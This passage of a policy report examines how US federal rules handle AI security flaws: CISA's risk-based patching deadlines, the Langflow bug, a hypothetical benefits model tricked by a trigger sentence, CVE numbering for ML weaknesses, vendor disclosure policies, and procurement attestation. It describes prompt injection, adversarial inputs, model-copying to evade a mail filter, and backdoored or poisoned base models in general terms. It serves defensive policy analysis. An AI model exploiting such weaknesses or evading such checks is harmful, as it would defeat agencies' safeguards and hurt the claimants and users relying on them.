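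The directive is less useful for hosted models. An agency can't authorise outsiders to test a provider's systems unless the provider agrees, in the contract or in a public policy. To decide what an agency's policy should cover, CISA suggests asking who would be responsible for fixing a flaw. If an agency's website has a chatbot that runs on a hosted model, the agency would have to fix its own instructions to the chatbot and the connections to its databases, so those belong in its policy. The provider would have to fix the model. A researcher who makes the chatbot misbehave may not know whether the flaw is in the model or in the agency's part of the system. The directive doesn't cover models on an internal network that only staff can reach.

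### Deadlines under BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive that sets deadlines according to risk. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives four questions that determine how quickly an agency has to act:

- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw, under its CVE identifier, in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
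- Does the attack give partial or total control?

The agency answers the question about exposure, and CISA publishes answers to the other three. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" means the agency must also examine the system for signs that an attacker has already got in.

| Status of the flaw and system | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
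|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |
| Exploited, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not listed as exploited, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not listed as exploited, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

In its announcement, CISA (2026) explained that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Under a 2019 directive, agencies had 15 days to fix critical flaws that CISA's scans found and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. The new scheme is stricter for the most dangerous flaws and more lenient for many others, which seems sensible if agencies have limited staff for patching.

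Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud services to adopt matching rules. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, other contractors must comply only if their contracts require it. However, CISA told agencies to review those contracts.

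### A code bug in Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting ready-made parts on a screen. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach its feature for checking user-submitted code over the network could make Langflow run their code without logging in. The bug, CVE-2025-3248, was in a product for AI developers but had nothing to do with how models learn.

Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) and the public vulnerability records give the sequence:

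- **February 2025:** Researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai report the bug.
- **Late March:** Langflow's developers release the fix.
- **7 April:** The security company VulnCheck publishes the CVE record, and the NVD entry appears.
- **9 April:** Another researcher publishes a working attack, and Horizon3.ai follows with its own.
- **About 11 April:** Decoy servers run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, start to record scans for the bug. Some of the scans try to fetch a file of passwords.
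- **5 May:** CISA lists the bug as exploited.
- **26 May:** Agencies' deadline passes.

The bug scored 9.8 out of 10. In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst chooses a word such as "low" or "high" for each of several properties, and the standard converts the words into numbers. For a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

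Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

AV is how the attacker reaches the system, AC is how complex the attack is, PR is what privileges it needs, and UI is whether a user has to take part. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker could reach Langflow over the network (0.85), with little difficulty (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without a user's help (0.85), so exploitability is 3.89. All three losses are high (0.56 each), so impact is 5.87. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

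According to NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, CISA gave agencies 21 days to apply the vendor's mitigations, follow CISA's guidance for cloud services, or stop using the product if no mitigation was available. Under the 2026 directive, they would have three days and would also have to check for intruders, whether or not the system was exposed to the internet.

The process worked, but CISA was slow to update its rating. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that CISA rated the bug as not automatable on 8 April and changed that only on 5 May, when it also listed the bug as exploited. If the 2026 deadlines had applied in April, an agency would have had 14 days to fix an exposed copy and could have left an internal one until its next major upgrade. That month, working attacks were public and strangers were scanning for the bug. An agency that waited for CISA's ratings would therefore have lost time,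 although the directive asks agencies to fix flaws as quickly as possible, with the deadlines as outer limits.

Agencies also had to know whether they had Langflow. According to CISA's entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-3248 (GCVE-0-2025-3248)*, the flaw affects a common component that different products may use. A search of those products' bills of materials should find Langflow, since it is ordinary software with a name and version number.

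### A weakness in a benefits model

Suppose claimants send their claims to the contractor's benefits model through the agency's public website, and a researcher finds that adding a certain sentence to a claim makes the model mark it for quick approval. The model learned this behavior from the past claims used in training; nobody planted it as a backdoor. The behavior lets a claimant avoid checks that the agency wants, so it fits CERT's definition of a vulnerability as something that allows a violation of a security policy.

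| Step | Langflow bug | Weakness in the benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Researchers report it to the developers | The researcher reports it to the agency |
| CVE identifier | Assigned by VulnCheck | Unlikely for a model built for one agency |
| CVSS score | 9.8 | Possible, but hard to interpret |
| NVD entry | Yes | None without an identifier |
| Exploited list | Added in May 2025 | Cannot be listed without an identifier |
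| Deadline | Set by CISA | The agency's own target |

The agency can receive the report under its disclosure policy if the website is in scope. The second step, assigning a CVE identifier, may not be possible. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined, a numbering organisation must not assign an identifier to a weakness in a product that is neither publicly available nor open to licensing. A model that a contractor built for a single agency could easily be such a product.

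This exclusion makes some sense, because a CVE identifier lets many organisations refer to the same flaw, and a model with one customer hardly needs that. But the identifier also triggers CISA's deadlines, so the agency loses that trigger even though its own system is at risk. The agency could still apply CISA's four questions itself. The website is public, and an attacker can automate the submission of claims but would probably gain only partial control. A comparable software flaw that CISA had not listed as exploited would therefore have a 14-day deadline.

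Fixing the model in 14 days might be impossible if it needed retraining. The agency could more easily send every claim containing the sentence to a human reviewer. Claimants might find other wordings that work, so the agency would also have to check a sample of the model's approvals for a while.

If the weakness instead comes from a public base model, hundreds of products could share it. An identifier would then be valuable, and the rules would allow one. The base model's developer could accept that the behaviour is a vulnerability. If the developer refused, another authorised organisation could still assign a number. The decision would then depend on someone's judgement about what the model was supposed to do.

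CISA's question about exposure, whether untrusted people can reach a system over a public network, is also a poor fit for models. An internal tool that summarises letters from the public has no internet address, but it processes text written by strangers, which is enough to permit prompt injection. An agency that answered CISA's question literally would class the tool as not exposed and give itself the longer deadline. Agencies should treat any model that processes outside material as exposed.

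### The 2020 thought experiment

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Their main example was a weakness in gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can alter an input to make a classifier trained this way give almost any wrong answer. CERT/CC had published a notice about this weakness, VU#425163, without a CVE identifier.

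They went through the program's rules one by one and concluded that the weakness should receive an identifier. The rules were not limited to code, and the program had previously assigned an identifier to a weakness in MD5, a hashing algorithm. The rules also required a single identifier where there was no secure way to use the affected method, so every product trained with gradient descent would share one.

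They had trouble rating the severity, which required them to imagine the "reasonable worst case". Gradient descent is used in everything from photo albums to cars, so they imagined an attacker who makes a self-driving car change lanes and crash. They gave it the same exploitability ratings as Langflow's. They rated the loss of confidentiality as none and the loss of integrity and availability as high, and the score was still 10.0.

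That result depends heavily on the attack's scope, which Spring and colleagues rated as "changed" because fooling the model also affects the car that contains it. CVSS uses a formula that gives higher scores when the scope is changed. With the scope "unchanged" and everything else the same, the score would be 9.1. Under either rating, a program that mislabels holiday photos would get the same score as the car. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was the wrong tool, since people had also complained about how it handles medical devices and industrial equipment.

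Other steps presented practical difficulties:

- **Notification:** There was no list of products that used the algorithm, and so no way to tell their vendors. Researchers had also known about the weakness for years and would wonder why it needed a number now.
- **Detection:** A scanner could not find the flaw by looking up a version number. Someone would have to record by hand which systems used which algorithms, and vendors might refuse to tell them.
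- **Repair:** No known version of gradient descent was secure, so operators would learn that they had a serious flaw but have no patch to install.

Spring and colleagues still saw some value in numbering. It could show agencies that they had adopted more vulnerable systems than they realised, and lead them to reconsider whether they needed each one. It might also get academic researchers and security teams to use the same terms. Several members of CERT/CC nevertheless preferred to record such problems as categories of weakness, just as the industry has a general entry for buffer overflows and separate CVE identifiers for those found in particular programs. MITRE had already created a category for models that handle manipulated inputs badly.

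This seems the better arrangement because a category is useful for warning every developer about a general problem, and an identifier for alerting particular customers that they have to act. Spring and colleagues considered a trained model "fairly clearly a product" to which the program could assign a number. The program had already numbered at least one weakness in a trained model, CVE-2019-20634, which affected Proofpoint's email filter. The filter put its scores in message headers, and researchers collected enough of them to build a copy of its model and learn how to get past the original.

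More recent cases show that prompt injection can qualify too, if it breaks a recognisable security boundary. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that let outsiders obtain a user's data. Piao and colleagues cite Cursor, an AI coding tool. Its developer fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, even though the company's disclosure policy doesn't mention AI. A flaw that discloses private files is easy to recognise as a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. The benefits model is a harder case because its only fault is a bad decision, and it was built to make decisions.

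### The 2025 order and a bill that failed

Trump's Executive Order 14306 called for AI software vulnerabilities to go through existing processes by November 2025. CISA was already doing this for code bugs, and had listed the Langflow flaw as exploited a month before Trump signed the order.

Flaws in learned behaviour are harder to handle, and the phrase "AI software vulnerabilities" does not make clear whether it covers them. CISA's patching directive, issued seven months after the November deadline, does not appear to clarify this, though it would have been a natural place to do so. CISA's announcement mentions AI only as something that attackers use, and the directive's patching deadlines rely on ratings that CISA publishes for CVE identifiers. The directive therefore shows that CISA can manage AI product flaws that have CVE identifiers, but it is not good evidence that Homeland Security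 has a working process for flaws in learned behaviour.

In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a more direct solution, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required updates to the NVD and the CVE program to cover AI vulnerabilities, and the creation of a public database of AI incidents. Congress did not pass it. The bill would have dealt with the numbering problem, but agencies would still have needed ways to score the flaws and respond to them.

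### What vendors accept

Most vulnerability reports have to reach a vendor before they can reach a federal database. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for receiving reports. The share was 8% among model providers and 68% among companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. A contractor might well use such a platform to fine-tune a base model, so a researcher could find it easier to report a flaw in the base model than in the platform.

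The vendors fell into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors acknowledged AI flaws and offered some way to report them, the 115 "silent" vendors accepted reports but did not mention AI, and the 103 "restrictive" vendors either had no reporting channel or refused AI reports. A silent vendor may still accept a report about AI, as Cursor did.

Whether a policy covers a flaw seems to depend partly on how the researcher describes it. Policies that named a security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, covered violations of that goal 91% of the time, while policies that named jailbreaking accepted it far less often. Jailbreaking was mentioned only 11 times, but the difference is large. A researcher who can show that a jailbreak exposes private records should therefore report the exposure and give the jailbreak as the method.

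The vendors' reasons for refusing reports are informative:

- Eight cited a lack of demonstrable security impact.
- Seven considered the behaviour normal for a model.
- Five wanted results that someone could reproduce.
- Four accepted the risk as low.
- Two said that they could not patch the problem.

The demand for reproducible results is fair, but it needs adjusting for models that choose their words partly at random. A report could give the number of attempts and the success rate, and CISA's ratings already allow for attacks that work only some of the time. The argument about normal behaviour is weaker, because an agency cares whether outsiders can manipulate its system even if every comparable model has the same problem.

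Legal protection for researchers is also patchy. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, but only 18% of the others do. Federal agencies must make that promise for their own systems. A researcher testing an agency's chatbot could therefore be safe from legal action by the agency but not by the company whose model the chatbot runs on.

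A report may also go to the wrong company. An application's developer often can't fix the base model, and the person who finds the flaw may not know which model the application uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that developers either forward such reports or name the models they use and link to the providers' policies. Naming the models would give researchers some of the information in an AI BOM without requiring the developer to publish all of it.

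### Patches that only partly work

Lohn and his CSET colleague Wyatt Hoffman argued in 2022 that imperfect patches move responsibility from the vendor to the user. With ordinary software, the vendor usually removes the flaw and the user mainly has to install the update. When a vendor can only reduce the likelihood of an attack on a model, the user must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

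The contractor might retrain the benefits model so that the researcher's sentence works 5% of the time instead of always, but the new version might also send more honest claims for slow manual checks. Neither the contractor nor CISA can say whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how much fraud the agency expects and how badly a delay would hurt claimants.

Statements from Google and OpenAI support the argument. Google told researchers that it does not accept jailbreaks as vulnerabilities because fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's safety don't suit bug bounties, which pay researchers for reports, because a developer cannot fix them one at a time. But Anthropic does pay for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, so not all vendors regard the effort as pointless.

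Vendors may use the point as an excuse. An agency can take responsibility for a remaining weakness only if it knows about the weakness, has measured results from before and after the patch, and can go back to the old version if the new one is worse. Vendors hold most of that information, and without it the agency cannot judge the risk it is accepting.

Under CISA's rule for exploited flaws, the default is that an agency stops using a product if there is no mitigation. Losing a tool such as Langflow is an inconvenience, since developers can build agents in other ways. It would be much harder for an agency to stop using a model around which it has reorganised its claims office, so NIST's advice to plan for operating without the model is worth following before anyone reports a flaw.

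### Secrecy when there is no patch

Security researchers normally give a vendor time to prepare a patch before they publish. According to Spring and colleagues, academic machine learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone, partly because nobody owns the algorithms they attack. If such attacks start to receive CVE identifiers, the two customs will conflict, and a widely used product could suddenly have a public, numbered flaw.

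The argument for keeping AI vulnerabilities secret is that publishing them helps attackers at once, while defenders have no fix to install. Some academics have gone further and recommended obscurity as one defence for machine learning. Spring and colleagues preferred the more cautious view that researchers don't yet know how to defend these algorithms. They thought security professionals would be happier with that view than with uncritical reliance on secrecy.

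There are also strong reasons to publish. A delay normally ends when a patch is ready, so if no patch is coming, the delay has no clear end point. CISA tells agencies to assume that someone malicious may already have found any weakness a well-meaning researcher reports. Users need to know about a weakness to respond by restricting the model's permissions, adding human review or switching the model off.

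The best way to disclose a vulnerability depends partly on who runs the model. The provider of a hosted model can add a filter for all its customers at once, so a few weeks of secrecy could protect them. Users of an open-weight model each have to act separately, and nobody has a complete list of them, so a warning has to be public to reach them. Either way, a researcher could announce that a weakness exists, name the affected models and describe possible precautions, while withholding the exact input that triggers it for a limited time. A capable attacker could still rediscover the input, but the delay would slow down people who only copy published attacks.

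### Whether the government can keep up

CISA has set demanding deadlines for agencies and itself. Under its guidance for exploited flaws that need a forensic check, an agency has two hours from the listing to identify the affected systems, 24 hours to collect evidence and patch, and 72 hours to finish a report. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies learned on Tuesday 27 October 2026 that they had until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites.

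The ratings behind the deadlines may be incomplete. CISA states that it publishes its three answers for every CVE identifier, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* put coverage at 45.8% when the directive came out. At that level, agencies would have to judge more than half of all numbered flaws themselves. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such ratings, and has a commercial reason to point out the gap. The missing ratings may also belong mostly to old or obscure flaws. Even so, an agency should check that a rating exists before building an automatic process that depends on it.

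Agencies don't always comply with CISA's orders either. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that, according to the Homeland Security inspector general, more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in an earlier directive on cloud security. Federal law requires agencies to follow these directives, but the inspector general concluded that CISA has no power to compel them. The figure suggests that many agencies will miss the new deadlines too, though the share may differ because configuring cloud services is different work from patching.

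CISA is also short of people. In October, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has started a year-long review of its services. DiMolfetta also reported that month that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving after nearly six years (*CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, 2026). CISA expects more work, since it has linked the new directive to the growing number of vulnerabilities people find with AI.

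Model weaknesses would add greatly to this workload because analysts would have to run each model many times to measure how often an attack succeeds. CISA could limit the extra work by focusing on widely used base models and on attacks that expose data or trigger actions. Agencies would then handle flaws in their own custom models, using the same four questions and recording the deadlines they set.

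## Security terms in federal contracts for AI

CISA's patching directives bind agencies, so most suppliers have to meet the deadlines only if a contract requires it. Nearly all the guidance on secure development also binds suppliers only through contracts. A NIST standard is advice, but the President or OMB can order agencies to follow it, and agencies can then refuse software from suppliers that don't. A clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has more force because it puts the same duty into contracts across the government.

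A supplier's signed promise also carries legal risk. Knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a crime. Under the False Claims Act, a company that obtains federal money through a false claim may owe three times the government's loss. Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026) reports that the act is still being enforced in cybersecurity. This legal risk matters most where the government accepts a supplier's word without checking it, as it did under the main federal rule on software until January 2026.

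### The attestation rule of 2022

*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), issued as OMB memo M-22-18, required agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following NIST's secure development practices. The rule covered software developed after 14 September 2022 and older software that had a major new version after that date. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest.

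CISA's standard form was not ready in time, so a second memo, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-23-16; Young, 2023), moved the deadlines to three and six months after OMB approved the form. CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024 (CISA, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, 2024), so the deadlines fell in about June and September of that year. The rule applied in full for only about 16 months before OMB withdrew it.

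CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) set out four practices that a company had to confirm it was using consistently:

1. It builds software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication, monitoring and encrypted credentials.
2. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
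3. It keeps provenance records for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and runs a program through which outsiders can report them.

The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the secure software development attestation form. Earlier drafts had required the signature of the chief executive or chief operating officer. An industry coalition objected that this would burden large vendors that sell many products, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. The signatory attested only "to the best of my knowledge", but the attestation also covered later versions of the product until the company notified agencies that its practices had changed. A company could avoid signing by attaching a report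 from an approved outside assessor.

A supplier that could not confirm all four practices could instead name the ones it lacked, describe how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan for catching up. If the agency was satisfied, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension.

### Which AI products the rule covered

Neither memo mentions AI, and nor does the form. However, Young defined software to include applications, cloud-based services and any product containing software, which takes in most of the AI that agencies buy. The exclusions in the second memo made the result depend on how an agency obtained a model:

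| How the agency obtained the AI | Attestation |
|---|---|
| Subscription to a hosted model | Required from the provider |
| Free pilot of a hosted model that normally costs money | Required from the provider |
| Product that contains another company's model | Required from the product's producer, but not from the model's developer |
| Open-weight model that the agency downloaded free | Not required |
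| Custom system that a contractor built under the agency's supervision | Not required if the agency could ensure secure practices throughout development |

The third case is the most troubling for AI. Young excused the makers of third-party components from attesting because the producer of the finished product is "best positioned to ensure its security". That is reasonable for a code library, which the producer can read and test, but less reasonable for a base model, whose weights may contain a hidden backdoor. Under this exclusion, the agency might receive no attestation that covers the base model's training.

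Even a company that trained its own model promised rather little by signing the attestation. CISA limited it to "code developed by the producer", which, read literally, could exclude the training data and the weights. The provider of a hosted model might have signed honestly without checking its data for poisoning. CISA also released the form four months before NIST published SP 800-218A, so CISA could not use NIST's advice about models in the form. M-22-18 directed agencies to follow updates to NIST's guidance, but suppliers attested only to the practices on the form.

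Under M-23-16, an agency's chief information officer decided whether software from a contractor counted as the agency's own. The custom benefits model could have qualified if the agency closely supervised the contractor's work. Nobody would then have signed an attestation, although officials would have been taking responsibility for a base model that they had not trained either.

### What M-26-05 withdrew and what it kept

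On 23 January 2026, Vought rescinded both memos. In their replacement, M-26-05, he argued mainly that the old rule imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and that it neglected insecure hardware.

Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that suit their own risks and missions. They may continue to use the attestation form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide an SBOM on request. M-22-18 also left SBOMs to each agency's discretion, so the main change is that the attestation form is now optional.

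Vought's memo does not mention AI or define software. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, says it is unclear whether he meant the term as broadly as Young did. An agency could plausibly keep an inventory that lists a chatbot but not the model behind it. The memo refers agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices", which a generous reader might take to include SP 800-218A.

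A footnote on cloud platforms in Vought's memo could be useful for hosted models. It says agencies that ask for an SBOM should specify that it covers the "runtime production environment", meaning the system that is serving customers. If the SBOM listed models, an agency could request a new one after an update and see whether the provider had replaced the model. The contract would have to require the SBOM to list models. It should also cite CISA's final 2026 list of SBOM contents, since the memo cites the 2025 draft.

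The case for withdrawing the rule is stronger than it may look. Suppliers of very different products signed the same form, and officials at the August 2024 meeting had already described confusion over who would enforce it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule made software safer. OMB had planned to collect figures on products that fell short, which would have given some evidence, but the full requirement had been in effect for little more than a year. Calling the rule "unproven" was accurate, though most security rules would also be unproven after so short a time.

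Whether the requirement was "burdensome" is harder to assess. CISA estimated that a response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is trivial for a company selling to the government. But that estimate covers only the paperwork, and a supplier that had to rebuild its development systems before signing would have needed far more time. Rescinding the requirement may also not save suppliers much. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* points out that they can no longer rely on one federal framework and have to track each agency's requirements. A small company that sells to five agencies could have to complete five questionnaires instead of one form. Kovacs's *White House Scraps ‘Burdensome’ Software Security Rules* notes that the US government and its allies had recently published guidance on the advantages of widespread SBOM adoption, which fits poorly with leaving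 the decision to each agency.

The law firm Wiley, in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), expected agencies to keep using the form in the short term, though some would give such checks a lower priority. The immediate loss for AI is probably small, because the form required so little information about models. Agencies can still ask for more, including evidence from the developer of a base model, but they can also write a weak policy and ask for almost nothing.

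### The missing FAR clause

An agency's policy can change with its leadership, as OMB's did. The FAR amendment planned in section 4(n) of Executive Order 14028 was meant to be more durable. Dempsey wanted the amendment to mention AI.

The FAR Council opened Case 2023-002, "Supply Chain Software Security", to write a rule on software security. In September 2025, the Federal Register's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed the case at the proposed-rule stage, with a proposal due in June 2026. The summary doesn't mention AI. It describes a rule that would let agencies use only software that complies with secure development practices and would have producers attest to this on a common form.

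The case then weakened when Vought rescinded the two OMB memos that its summary cites as part of the rule's basis, and again when the council began rewriting the whole FAR. The rewrite follows an order from President Trump to keep only provisions that a statute requires or that are otherwise necessary, for instance to protect national security. The council's new text on supply-chain security, published in June 2026, incorporated seven earlier cases. FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) lists them, and 2023-002 is not included.

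The council does not appear to have published a proposal under the case or formally dropped it. The FAR Council's autumn 2025 agenda statement, *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*, listed the case among rules that support national security, so the rewrite does not necessarily rule it out. The 2021 order also remains in force. But Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* reports that the Trump administration had already retracted a separate Biden directive to add the collection of attestations to the FAR, and many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form. Five years after the 2021 proposal, there is still no clause for suppliers that could name AI.

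Other parts of the rewrite may affect AI indirectly. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes new terms for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government data that isn't secret. Cloud services that handle it for a contractor, including hosted models, would need to meet at least FedRAMP's "Moderate" security baseline. Contractors could not use data from the government for their own purposes, even if nobody had marked it as sensitive, unless it was public or they had lawfully obtained it elsewhere. On that reading, the benefits contractor could not train a model for other customers on the agency's past claims. These terms would protect the government's data from the supplier but do little to guard against a poisoned model.

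A rule on reporting cyber incidents, FAR Case 2021-017, is further along. Its 2023 draft would have required contractors to report incidents within eight hours and maintain SBOMs, and would have covered some commercial products. The council gave September 2026 as the target for a final version, but Morgan Lewis warns that the text may differ from the draft. If the final rule keeps the SBOM requirement, it would restore by regulation something close to what OMB left to each agency's choice. To cover AI models, the rule would still need to define "component" to include them.

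The FAR Council has also proposed widening Part 39 of the FAR, which covers information technology, so that later rules can address emerging technologies. As of late October 2026, it had not used the FAR to govern even the government's own use of AI in evaluating bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### Contract terms written for AI

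While the general clause stalled, OMB, GSA and Congress wrote terms specifically for AI. Most of them deal with problems other than supply-chain vulnerabilities.

OMB's April 2025 memo M-25-22 governs how agencies buy AI, and mainly covers competition and control of data. Agencies are to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. Contracts must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and agencies are to ask vendors for documents such as model cards to judge whether they are. A security team could also use a model card to help identify a product's base model, though OMB did not write the requirement for that purpose.

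GSA published a draft clause in March 2026 for the standing contracts through which many agencies buy commercial products. It would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use, report security incidents quickly and take responsibility for the conduct of the companies whose models they use. That responsibility would partly close the gap M-23-16 left for third-party components. The draft also covers data rights, American-made AI and ideological neutrality.

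FedRAMP authorises hosted AI services in much the same way as other cloud services. In August 2025 it began giving priority to AI assistants for federal workers, which means they are reviewed sooner but adds no test for backdoors. Its security requirements come from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Meeting them can show that a provider controls access to its servers and monitors them, which protects the model weights from intruders, but it cannot show that the training data was clean.

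The defense authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, comes closest to what Dempsey and Grotto wanted. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering model weights and training data as well as code. The framework must address tampering, theft and supply-chain risks such as data poisoning. The department is then to write the framework into its contract rules. Until it does, section 1513 places no duties on suppliers. Section 1512 also requires a department-wide policy on AI security. By early December 2026, Congress had not completed the fiscal 2027 act, so the AI provisions in that act were not yet law.

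| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds | Supply-chain vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Issued April 2025 | Agencies, and AI vendors through their contracts | Hardly addressed |
| M-26-04 | Issued December 2025 | Agencies, and vendors of language models through their contracts | Not addressed |
| GSA clause | Draft, March 2026 | Contractors on GSA's schedules, if adopted | Partly, through disclosure and incident reports |
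| FedRAMP | In operation | Cloud providers seeking authorisation | Addressed for the cloud service, not for learned behaviour |
| Section 1513 | Law since December 2025, to be carried out through contract rules | Defense Department first, its contractors later | Addressed directly |

In 2025, Congress suggested that the department might build its AI framework on existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defense contractors protect sensitive information. Morgan Lewis reports that the department had paused CMMC's Level 2 certifications by September 2026.

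### Self-attestation and outside assessment

The Defense Department created CMMC because self-attestation failed. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a CSET study of what AI policy could learn from cybersecurity procurement, reports that the department at first let suppliers certify their own compliance. In 2019, auditors examined nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70% claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, while 13% met the minimum requirements.

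A supplier may misunderstand a control or be optimistic about its own systems, so not all of that gap is dishonesty. The gap would probably be wider for AI, where a term like "checked for poisoning" has no agreed meaning. But the figures concern contractors protecting government information, and nobody seems to have run a comparable check on the 2024 software form.

To fix this, the department planned to have outsiders assess suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that the plan would let private assessors decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. After receiving 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

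Cost was the other difficulty. Schoemaker puts the annual cost per company at about $14,300 for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification. Across roughly 80,000 companies, the difference is about $1.8 billion a year, excluding the cost of meeting the controls. A large contractor would hardly notice $37,000, but the expense could deter a ten-person firm that fine-tunes open-weight models from selling to the government, leaving agencies with fewer and larger suppliers.

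The 2026 pause suggests that the department never solved this problem. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* considers businesses' difficulty in meeting existing standards a likely part of the reason for the pause. The security duties remain, so suppliers are still liable for false claims about their compliance while certification is on hold. The FAR Council's June proposal would also rely on suppliers' own declarations. Before declaring that it uses no prohibited products, a supplier would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already holds, but it would not need an audit.

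Schoemaker considered FedRAMP a better precedent. Under FedRAMP, an approved outside firm assesses one cloud product and reports to the government, which makes the final decision. Many agencies can then rely on the result. He expected this to suit AI because an agency usually buys a particular system, so assessors would not have to inspect the whole company.

The comparison holds well for hosted models, with two reservations. A provider may update its model every few weeks, and an assessment of the old version is little guide to how the new one behaves. Assessors also have no reliable test for backdoors. They could still confirm that the supplier kept the training records it claims to have, restricted access to the weights and ran the data checks it described. This would catch false or careless attestations, which is worth paying for when a great deal depends on the model.

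Schoemaker recommends matching the level of checking to the risk. He criticises OMB's 2024 guidance on AI for putting a sorting arm on an assembly line in the same category as the seeker on a missile. By the same logic, an agency might accept a signed statement for a tool that summarises public documents but require an outside assessment for a model that decides benefit claims. The supplier's size should not determine the category, since a small firm's model can do as much harm as a large firm's. To help small firms, the government could pay for the assessment or let several agencies rely on the same one.

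Agency staff also need to understand what they are asking vendors for. A contracting officer who doesn't know what a base model is, for example, won't think to ask which one a product uses. The Defense Department made its rules for sensitive information mandatory by 2017 but did not formally set out training for its own workforce until 2020, and a 2023 inspector general's report found that employees did not consistently complete it. Staff knowledge matters more under M-26-05 because each agency now has to write its own policy.

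Contract terms that help trace a flaw, such as requirements to name the base model and answer questions about new risks by a deadline, would cost a small supplier very little. The benefits contractor should already have the information, and the agency can check much of it without an auditor. If the contractor pays another company for a hosted model, the agency has no direct contract with that company, but the contractor could require the same answers from it.

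## Barring AI suppliers as supply-chain risks

The government can also exclude a supplier entirely, whatever terms the supplier would accept. Officials need only find a risk that someone will tamper with the supplier's product, even if the product has no known flaw. In 2026 the Defense Department used this power against Anthropic, an American developer, and two federal courts reached opposite results under different statutes.

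### The two exclusion powers

The older power, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*), began as a 2010 law about the military's reliance on a global technology industry. The newer one, the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

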